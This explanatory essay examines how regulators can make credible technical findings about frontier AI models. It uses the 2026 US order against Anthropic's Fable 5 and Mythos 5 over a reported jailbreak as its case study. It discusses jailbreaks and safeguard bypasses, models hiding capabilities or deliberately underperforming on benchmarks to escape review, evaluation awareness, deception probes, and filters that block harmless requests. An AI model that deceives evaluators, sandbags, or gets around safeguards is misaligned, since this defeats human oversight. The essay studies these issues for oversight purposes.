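# Can regulators make credible technical findings about the internals and behaviour of frontier AI models?

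## What a technical finding about an AI model is, and what makes one credible

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to test, restrict and investigate these models, which involves making claims about them, such as that one can help a novice build a weapon or that a certain line of questioning can get past another's safeguards. A technical finding is an authority's official conclusion on such a question of scientific or engineering fact, which it uses to support a decision. Governments can now make a company withdraw a model, as the United States did in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a mistaken finding either harms the company and everyone who relied on the product or leaves a dangerous model in use.

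AI regulators are new to making technical findings, but drug and environmental agencies have made them for decades, and lawyers and sociologists have studied how they do it. The fields are only loosely comparable. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier models, partly because it is hard to define the product and partly because the harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to. But like AI regulators, the older agencies had to make decisions before the science was settled, and the companies they regulated often knew more than they did.

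### Weights, activations and safeguards

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A computer converts the input text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights by making repeated small adjustments to billions of them to improve the model's outputs, and they then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. The activations are the intermediate values in the calculation, and they change with the input. The weights and activations together are the model's internals.

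Engineers do not write a model's weights by hand, so owning the weights does not mean understanding them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), a paper on how outsiders could safely test models, notes that even developers have limited insight into their models' internal mechanisms. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals.

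A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a filter that checks each question and answer and blocks some of them. A jailbreak is a way to get past safeguards, such as disguising a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. Refusal training generally leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak can bring it out.

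### Black-box and white-box access

A tester with black-box access can send the model questions and read the answers, much as a customer can. White-box access lets the tester inspect or alter the internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) explains that this lets the tester mount stronger attacks, study the model's workings more thoroughly, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, perhaps to remove its refusals and see what it does without them. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to such things as the company's code, training data, documents and internal test results, from which a regulator may well learn more than from the weights.

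Tlaie and Farrell describe one intermediate level of access, "de facto" white-box access, in which a tester can run any process on the model but cannot copy it. This addresses companies' concern that someone could steal the model's weights.

Researchers disagree about how far black-box testing can go. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum that an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, needs no theory of what happens inside, and is guaranteed to give results that match how the system behaves in practice. Tlaie and Farrell argue that black-box testing mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. The 2024 paper's guarantee does seem too strong, because the results hold only for the questions the auditor asked and the version the auditor was given, and only if the model acts the same way outside the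 test. Tlaie and Farrell also overreach when they write that direct inspection reveals hidden harmful capabilities whatever the setting, since that depends on how well interpretability works, which needs its own evidence.

### Four kinds of finding

A capability finding is a conclusion that a model can do something, such as discover an unknown flaw in software or talk a non-expert through making a pathogen. One successful run can establish it, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the tester may have prompted the model badly, supplied too few tools or stopped too soon.

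A safeguard finding is that people can defeat the protections on a model. Testers look for this by red-teaming, which means attacking the model as a hostile user would, and they need only black-box access. A working jailbreak shows that the safeguard can fail, but not how much skill the attack took or whether the answer would have helped a criminal. Safeguard findings also become outdated quickly, since a company can add a filter overnight without changing the model's weights.

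People easily confuse a model's capabilities with its safeguards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, treated them separately. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order covered a model with certain dangerous capabilities even if its users received it with safeguards attached. Conversely, a jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but the model may have no dangerous capabilities for them to guard.

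A behavioural finding is a claim about how often a model does something, such as deceive a user or ignore an instruction to stop. That rate depends on which situations the tester chose to count. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the same model can act very differently from one application to the next, which makes any single figure for its "inherent risk" suspect. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Toxicologists do not have this problem, because a chemical such as formaldehyde cannot recognise a test.

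The most ambitious kind of finding is that a model has a certain internal state or aim, such as that it is concealing information or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. This is hard to establish from outputs alone, because a model with the aim and a model without it may write the same words. White-box methods provide stronger evidence. A tester can use a steering vector to add a chosen pattern to the model's activations and see how the output changes, or use concept erasure to remove a pattern and see whether the behaviour disappears. A clean result shows that the pattern helps cause the output, but calling the pattern an aim requires a separate argument.

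### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A model's refusals, however many, cannot show that it is unable to write workable instructions for a weapon, whereas one set of such instructions shows that it can. If each independent attempt to draw out a dangerous answer has a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 3/*n*. So 3,000 failed attempts rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above one in a thousand. If users then made a million such attempts, a thousand could succeed without contradicting the test.

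*Science and Trans-Science* (Alvin Weinberg, 1972) describes the same difficulty in testing whether low doses of radiation cause mutations in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that standard-setters then accepted for the public, should raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Checking this directly would take about eight billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million even at 60 per cent. Weinberg added that no finite experiment, however large, can prove that something is totally harmless.

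A query costs less than a mouse, so AI testers can run more trials than toxicologists and push the statistical limit much further. But the calculation is valid only if the attempts in the test resemble later ones, and attackers search for a prompt that works and share it rather than picking prompts at random.

The asymmetry is strongest for capabilities and safeguards. It is weaker for behaviour, because one bad episode is little evidence of how often the behaviour occurs, and it almost disappears for aims, whose presence is as hard to establish as their absence. An authority can therefore sometimes base a finding against a model on one good demonstration, but when it clears a model, it can honestly report only who looked, what access they had, and how hard they looked.

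### Where the science stops

Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can put to science but science cannot answer. He took examples from nuclear reactors. Experts agree that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, the result would be a catastrophe unless the plant had some further countermeasure. They disagree about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Engineers can draw up a tree of possible faults and multiply the probabilities, but they have no proof that the tree includes every way to fail. Judgements about AI safeguards raise the same problem. Testers can establish what a model will output once its filter is off, but the chance that someone will get the filter off by a method nobody has yet thought of is a trans-scientific question.

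A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never settle with questions that it cannot settle yet. Much of what regulators want to know about AI models probably belongs to the second group, because better tools could answer it. Regulators therefore have a reason to date their findings and plan to reopen them.

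Weinberg's remedy was a division of labour. Scientists should settle what science can settle and say plainly where it ends, something he thought they were reluctant to do. Formal hearings with cross-examination should deal with the remaining disputes, and politics should handle the choice of values. This assumes that an honest expert can find the line between science and policy. Sheila Jasanoff's *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a short account of her work since *The Fifth Branch* (1990), holds that advisers and agencies draw that line as they give and take advice, and that it does not exist beforehand. In a related article, Jasanoff describes how opponents of a rule take apart its scientific claims and expose the weak points. The regulator must then rebuild a plausible rationale, and every party tries to label as "science" the part it wants to control. On this view, calling a question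 about a model "purely technical" also decides who gets to answer it, so the label deserves scrutiny.

Wendy Wagner (1995) takes a position somewhere between the two in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*. She thinks experts can usually separate the science from the policy, but that agencies don't. She argues that agencies exaggerate what science contributed to their decisions in order to escape responsibility for their choices. She calls this the science charade, and says it can be intentional or unintentional.

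Wagner gives the example of an agency estimating what concentration of formaldehyde in drinking water would give people a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. The agency has studies of animals at high doses. It must first decide whether to count every tumour or only the malignant ones, and science offers little guidance on that. Statisticians can then calculate the effect of the high dose. Next, the agency must choose a curve to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and several curves are scientifically plausible. This choice can affect the result more than anything else. Wagner reports that for the sweetener saccharin, it moved the estimate from one death per billion people exposed to 1,200 cancer cases per million. Finally, the agency must extrapolate from animals to humans, often by simply assuming that humans are a hundred times more sensitive. The resulting number looks like a measurement,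 but it depends on at least three policy choices.

A capability finding can likewise contain hidden choices. Executive Order 14110 was concerned with models that "substantially" lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological and other weapons. To apply such a test, somebody has to pick the laboratory tasks and decide how success at them carries over to a real attack, which nobody can ethically run as an experiment. Only scoring the model's performance on the tasks is purely scientific, and deciding how much help counts as substantial is entirely a policy choice.

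Legislators have sometimes tried to avoid the problem. In American pollution law, Wagner writes, agencies had issued fewer than 15 per cent of the necessary science-based standards by 1987, and Congress began to require whatever the available technology could achieve. That approach produced on average three times as many final standards in the same time. The compute threshold is a counterpart in AI law. It sorts models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which is easy to check and hard to dispute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that more efficient training can let dangerous models fall below the threshold. An authority that wants to act against a particular model will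 eventually need a finding about that model.

### Expertise capture

Expertise capture occurs when a regulator's judgement comes to follow that of the industry it regulates because the industry holds the knowledge, the data or the staff. It differs from bribery, in which an official gets something in return for a decision, and from political pressure, in which a minister or president wants a certain answer and the experts know that the evidence supports a different one. In expertise capture everyone may be sincere, and officials believe the company's account because it is the best one they have.

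Regulators were suspected of siding with companies long before frontier AI. Weinberg reports that Harold Green, a law professor, accused the regulatory staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission of siding with applicants against members of the public in licensing hearings. Weinberg was unconvinced, and pointed out that applicants found the staff's reviews painfully slow and searching. Their disagreement shows how hard this is to judge from outside, because an authority that has checked a company's claim and agrees with it looks the same as one that agrees but could not check. The difference is whether the authority had the means to reach a different answer.

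An agency also cannot solve the problem by letting rival interests contest each other's claims, as Weinberg half hoped. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, argues that contests between interest groups discredit good science along with bad, and that the agencies and courts overseeing them sometimes lack the competence to judge who won. The developer of a frontier model has a large advantage in such a contest because it holds the weights, the training records and the results of its own tests, and employs many of the people who can interpret them. Its competitors have much of the same knowledge, but they are interested parties too.

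### How American courts review a finding

In the United States, people who object to an agency's finding can often ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Two Supreme Court decisions from June 1983 show what judges look for.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license power plants on the assumption that radioactive waste in permanent storage would never leak. The Commission had admitted that this was uncertain, since water might get into the salt beds if, for instance, an earthquake fault opened or a meteor struck. A lower court had struck the assumption down. The Supreme Court restored it because the Commission had disclosed the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose and offset it with pessimistic figures elsewhere in the same table. The justices also held that a court "must generally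 be at its most deferential" when an agency is making predictions "at the frontiers of science", as the Commission was.

Eighteen days later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the federal road safety agency, which had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Manufacturers had planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that owners could easily detach, and the agency said it could no longer predict a benefit. The Court did not reject the agency's reading of the field studies, but it sent the decision back because the agency had never considered requiring airbags, which it still believed to work. The Court held that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency may act under uncertainty, but merely citing "substantial uncertainty" does not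 justify its decision. It must also explain why it has reversed itself, and a court will not supply reasons that the agency left out.

Courts have since continued to defer to agencies on the facts, and may now defer more. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. A year later, in a case about a railway's environmental review, it told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) records the decision as unanimous. The law firm Fredrikson takes the ruling as a sign that the justices do not intend to extend the 2024 decision to factual questions. A commentary from Columbia Law School, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), objects that the ruling went beyond precedent by covering choices that mix law with fact. An American agency that called a model dangerous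 could therefore expect a court to defer much more to its science than to its reading of the statute.

Wagner, however, lists judicial review among the incentives for the science charade. If judges defer most at the frontiers of science, an agency has an incentive to describe its choices as frontier science. *Baltimore Gas* is an example. The opinion treats the no-leak assumption as a scientific prediction and, a few pages later, calls it "a policy judgment". Victor Gilinsky, a member of the Commission, had objected that it ought to face the question of whether to license reactors at all, given the waste problem, instead of hiding its answer behind a table of numbers. A finding can therefore survive in court and still be wrong, or be a policy choice presented as science.

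### Five questions to put to a finding

1. What evidence did the authority see? A company's summary of its tests, the full transcripts and direct access to the model are very different things, and the access has to suit the kind of finding. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access and methods the auditors had.

2. Could the authority test that evidence itself? It needs staff, computing power and permission, and a shortage of any one of them may leave it repeating what it was told.

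3. Who else shaped the finding? The developer is the obvious candidate, but a competitor, another government department or an outside laboratory may have supplied the decisive claim.

4. Did the authority publish its reasons? Some secrecy is defensible here, since a full description of a jailbreak is also a set of instructions. An authority can still say what kind of finding it made, how sure it is, and which steps were policy choices.

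5. How could the authority revise the finding? Models and safeguards change within weeks. A finding is easier to trust if it names the result that would overturn it, and if somebody other than the authority can ask for a fresh look.

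## The 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Eighteen days later the department withdrew the order. Officials had issued it after hearing that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and they never published the evidence. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, leaked letters and reporters' unnamed sources.

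### From release to reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for helping trusted companies repair their software before attackers can exploit it. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included filters called classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately set to block many harmless requests as well as hacking requests.

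Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. They also cite a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. According to that report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

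Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in its first days, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Both models were offline by 10 pm.

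Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington on the Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had more than 100 members. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

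The dispute over the Glasswing list might explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain it, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get past and went only to organisations that Anthropic trusted.

### The "is informed" letter

Export controls normally work through published lists of goods and technologies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can act more quickly by telling one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not make them public.

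The Bureau of Industry and Security regulation that Lutnick cited allows the bureau to send a company a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia or one of several other countries. It does not require the bureau to show the company any evidence. If the company then applies for a licence, the bureau starts from a presumption of refusal.

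The reasons also don't have to survive the usual review in court. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down "arbitrary or capricious" decisions and generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments. Under that law, the road safety agency had to justify itself to the Supreme Court when it scrapped a seatbelt rule. But a 2018 provision in the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from both the test and the comment requirement, so the Commerce Department had no such duty when it shut down a product with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users.

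One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the firm argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The objection is serious because the bureau had advised since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to such use. But the objection concerns the meaning of a statute, so a court could rule on it without considering whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

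The choice of regulation also made the official finding hard to examine. The regulation formally required Lutnick to find a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that his letter named that risk. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The regulation defines these uses as work on military equipment, such as developing, operating or repairing it. Searching for flaws in civilian software does not obviously fit that definition.

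The jailbreak still mattered to the legal case. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that if the department wanted to stop particular dangerous outputs from going abroad, it could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block them. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were too weak.

### A grave bypass or a narrow one

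David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. Rozenshtein quotes him saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), officials told Politico that they turned to export controls as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. A second researcher had reported a jailbreak, and according to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if Americans could break the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

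Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour and not hacking help in general. Anthropic said the model had pointed out a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the government had supplied only "verbal evidence", although Anthropic had seen a written report that it took to be the source. According to the statement, testers including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help.

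Both sides accepted that the jailbreak worked. They disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused to deal with it and how much it would help an attacker.

The accounts of the refusal can be reconciled, because Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon but did not refuse to fix it. Bove cites Politico's report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take the model down voluntarily. But a source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials had given no earlier sign of seeing a national security threat, and 90 minutes is not long enough to retrain a safeguard. Anthropic had a new safeguard in place within three weeks.

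The government could have tested how much the jailbreak helped an attacker. A jailbreak may unlock things that only the strongest models can do, or things that any chatbot can do. Sacks's phrase "cyber weapon" implies that this jailbreak unlocked the more advanced capabilities, but the government has published no evidence of that. Anthropic's published test results support the view that it unlocked things any chatbot can do.

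### The comparison tests and the new classifier

Anthropic tested weaker models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several could find the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

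The Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, produced the most awkward result for the government. If it can do the same work as Fable 5, then keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence doesn't deny them any capability shown in Amazon's examples.

Anthropic showed that other models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's examples, but it did not rule out that someone could use the same technique to get something more dangerous out of Fable 5. Anthropic also has not said how many attempts each model had, or whether its testers told the weaker models where in the code to look, which would make the flaws much easier to find. Its first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only the discovery of flaws. It first mentioned the exploit code in its post of 30 June, perhaps because it had not seen all the evidence earlier.

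CyberScoop reports that some outside security and AI experts sided with Anthropic. They said nobody had shown a way to get past the safeguards and reach the new capabilities that worried officials. They were right on the public evidence, though the government may have had evidence it did not publish.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the technique, and reports that it blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts. That figure covers only this technique. If one attempt in a hundred got through, and each was independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic monitors for misuse, so a run of blocked requests might attract attention, and the company says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

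The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, its users get very little extra safety in return, and the classifier mainly served to end the dispute.

The most useful opinion would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the department's order. But CAISI does not appear to have published this assessment, so outsiders cannot tell what it tested, when, or whether the phrase is its own.

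CAISI may not have been free to publish. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites reports that the administration told CAISI in early June to stop issuing public assessments. CAISI also lacked a permanent head. Khanna (2026) complains in *Letter to Commerce on CAISI* that the administration ousted the last one in April after four days in the job.

### Amazon's part in the finding

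Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models. It was one of the first companies to receive Mythos through Glasswing. These ties make its report more believable in one respect, because an investor stands to lose money by exposing a fault in its own investment. Amazon also has reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, but there is no sign that it exaggerated. Its researchers tested the product, documented the fault and told the developer, as good testers should.

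The trouble was the route the finding took to the government. Researchers reported it to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who passed it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a phone call. Qualifications can easily get lost along such a route, and at least one had no effect. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. Amazon has declined to discuss the conversations.

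IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays Politico's account that Amodei's arguments left officials "unmoved" because the officials felt that Amazon's findings were proof. They seem to have relied on Amazon's reputation instead of checking the findings. Comparing Fable 5 with other models on Amazon's examples would have required only the report, some competent testers and ordinary access to the other models, and CAISI could probably have done it over a weekend.

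### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was harder to settle because the word "jailbreak" covers both a trick that gets a model to do routine security work and one that turns it into an expert hacker. According to Herrera and Nolan, the press reported that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, but many AI security experts say no model has such safeguards. Every frontier model on the market would fail that standard. Anthropic made the same complaint on 12 June, saying the government's standard would halt new releases across the industry.

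Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with four criteria, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column below applies the scale to the Fable 5 jailbreak, as far as public accounts allow.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Fable 5 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes users far beyond existing tools and could speed up even experts | Low, if Anthropic's comparison tests are sound |
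| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low on the published examples |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works at the first or second try, with little skill | Probably high, since Anthropic itself called the jailbreak simple |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Uncertain: Amazon found it within days but did not publish it |

The table suggests that both sides could have been sincere. Officials were alarmed at how quickly and easily researchers had got past the safeguards, which the last two criteria measure. Anthropic pointed to how little the jailbreak made possible, which the first two measure. The company has not said how to combine the four scores. Adding them would give this jailbreak a middling result, while multiplying them would give it a very low one. The low result seems more accurate, because even an easy jailbreak poses little threat if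 it only helps people do what anyone can already do.

With an agreed scale, officials would have had to say what they thought the jailbreak unlocked. They could still have been wrong, but Anthropic could then have answered their claim directly.

The draft measures capability gain against tools that are already widely available, so each new release raises the baseline, and a jailbreak that scores high one year may score low the next. That is fair to any single developer, but the overall danger could keep growing without any one jailbreak being rated serious. The companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it. How much danger justifies a recall is a policy choice of the kind that Wagner found agencies presenting as science, and a government that adopted the industry's cut-off would be letting the industry make that choice.

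### Executive Order 14409 and the case for secrecy

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order meant to prepare the government for such models. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, has only a consulting role.

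The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. This did not help Anthropic, because Lutnick used a different law. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The libertarian Cato Institute seldom agrees with that think tank, but its publication *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) also calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, and the White House declined to publish it.

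There are good reasons to keep part of this secret, beyond the risk of publishing a working jailbreak. A developer that knew the benchmark questions could train its model to do badly on them to escape review. Publishing evidence that a foreign intelligence service is trying to gain access to a model could expose the source of that evidence. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but she points out that export controls have long combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and processing speeds for computers, so that companies can tell whether the controls cover their products.

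These reasons do not justify how the government handled Fable 5. Lutnick could have said what kind of fault officials had found, and how serious they thought it was, without helping any attacker, as Anthropic did in general terms within hours. He also withheld the details from Anthropic, which already had a report of the jailbreak and had to fix it, so withholding them did nothing to keep the technique from spreading.

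The best remaining defence of the order is that officials had intelligence they could not share about diversion, perhaps connected with the Korean firm. That would fit the regulation they cited and explain why they included Mythos 5. But it would mean that the public argument over the jailbreak was largely irrelevant, and that Sacks had publicly given the wrong reason.

### Staff and computing for government testers

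When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators, set up teams for shared research, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. It has not said how large that allocation will be.

Government testers need help from the developer's engineers, who know best how to prompt the model well, and computing power to make more attempts. With both, a failure to draw out a dangerous capability would be stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

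The same help could lead to expertise capture. Anthropic's engineers will be available to explain why a worrying result is a false alarm, and because they will often be right, the evaluators may get used to believing them. If the tests run on Anthropic's machines, the company may be able to see what the government is looking for. It could also cut the computing allocation after a result it disliked.

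In June the government had the opposite problem, overriding Anthropic on Amazon's word. Officials who cannot judge a technical claim have to decide whom to trust, and if Anthropic's staff had been in the room, they might have trusted Anthropic just as readily as they trusted Amazon. Anthropic also made its promises while it needed the government's goodwill. Bove notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and that the possibility of another shutdown threatened the sale.

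On the published terms, Anthropic's help will probably make the government better at running tests but more dependent on the company when interpreting the results. The NSA's classified benchmark offers some protection because the government chooses the questions. To limit that dependence further, the government would also need to keep its own records, publish results without the company's approval, and have enough staff and computing power to repeat an important test alone. Anthropic's promises do not provide any of this, though they do not rule it out.

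### The five questions

The evidence officials saw before the order was either Amazon's report or someone's description of it. It is unknown whether anyone in government had tried the technique. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, two from each party, asked about this in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), requesting the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the bodies that took part. Officials had access to Fable 5 because it was on public sale.

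The government could have tested the claim through CAISI and the NSA, but there is no sign that it did so before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic describes CAISI's tests correctly, their results contradicted the claim.

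Amazon supplied the decisive claim. The NSA had wanted controls anyway, for reasons that may have had little to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic then contributed heavily to the reversal by building the new classifier and running the only published comparison tests.

Lutnick published no technical reasons for imposing the controls, and hardly any for lifting them. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Four days later, in a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, but he did not publish the evaluation.

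The government reversed its position in eighteen days, which is quick for any agency. But it had not said what result would make it do so, and the House members had to ask what the criteria were and who would apply them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he reserved the right to alter the list of approved users "at any time". According to the German broadcaster DW, he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and to cooperate with the government, but a promise to cooperate is not evidence about a jailbreak. The government has not said whether it decided that its finding was wrong, that the new classifier had fixed the fault, or that Anthropic had conceded enough.

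## What examining a model's internals can show

The dispute over Fable 5 was about what people could get the model to write, which testers can check by trying. Other questions are harder to answer from outside. If a model fails a test of hacking skill, it may lack the skill or may be hiding it, and its answers could look the same either way. Developers and a few government testers have therefore started to look for evidence in models' activations. They can train a detector on the activations, break them into parts that people can name, or change them and watch what the model does. These methods still give indirect evidence of behaviour, as a protein level in a drug trial gives indirect evidence of a patient's health, so each needs its own validation.

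### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for deception, a researcher gathers texts in which a model lies and others in which it tells the truth, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at one layer. Each recording is a list of numbers, *h*, usually thousands long. The researcher then uses a computer to find a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, that make the score *w·h* + *b* high for the lying texts and low for the truthful ones. When the model later writes new text, any score above a set threshold is flagged. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

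A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can separate almost any two small sets of text, so good results on its training examples prove very little. A convincing test uses new examples, on other subjects and in other styles, and includes honest text that is unusual in some way. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, could trigger deception probes.

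Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations carry information about deception. A model processing a novel about a con man may carry that information without deceiving anybody. To show that the information affects what the model does, a researcher has to alter it in the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Features

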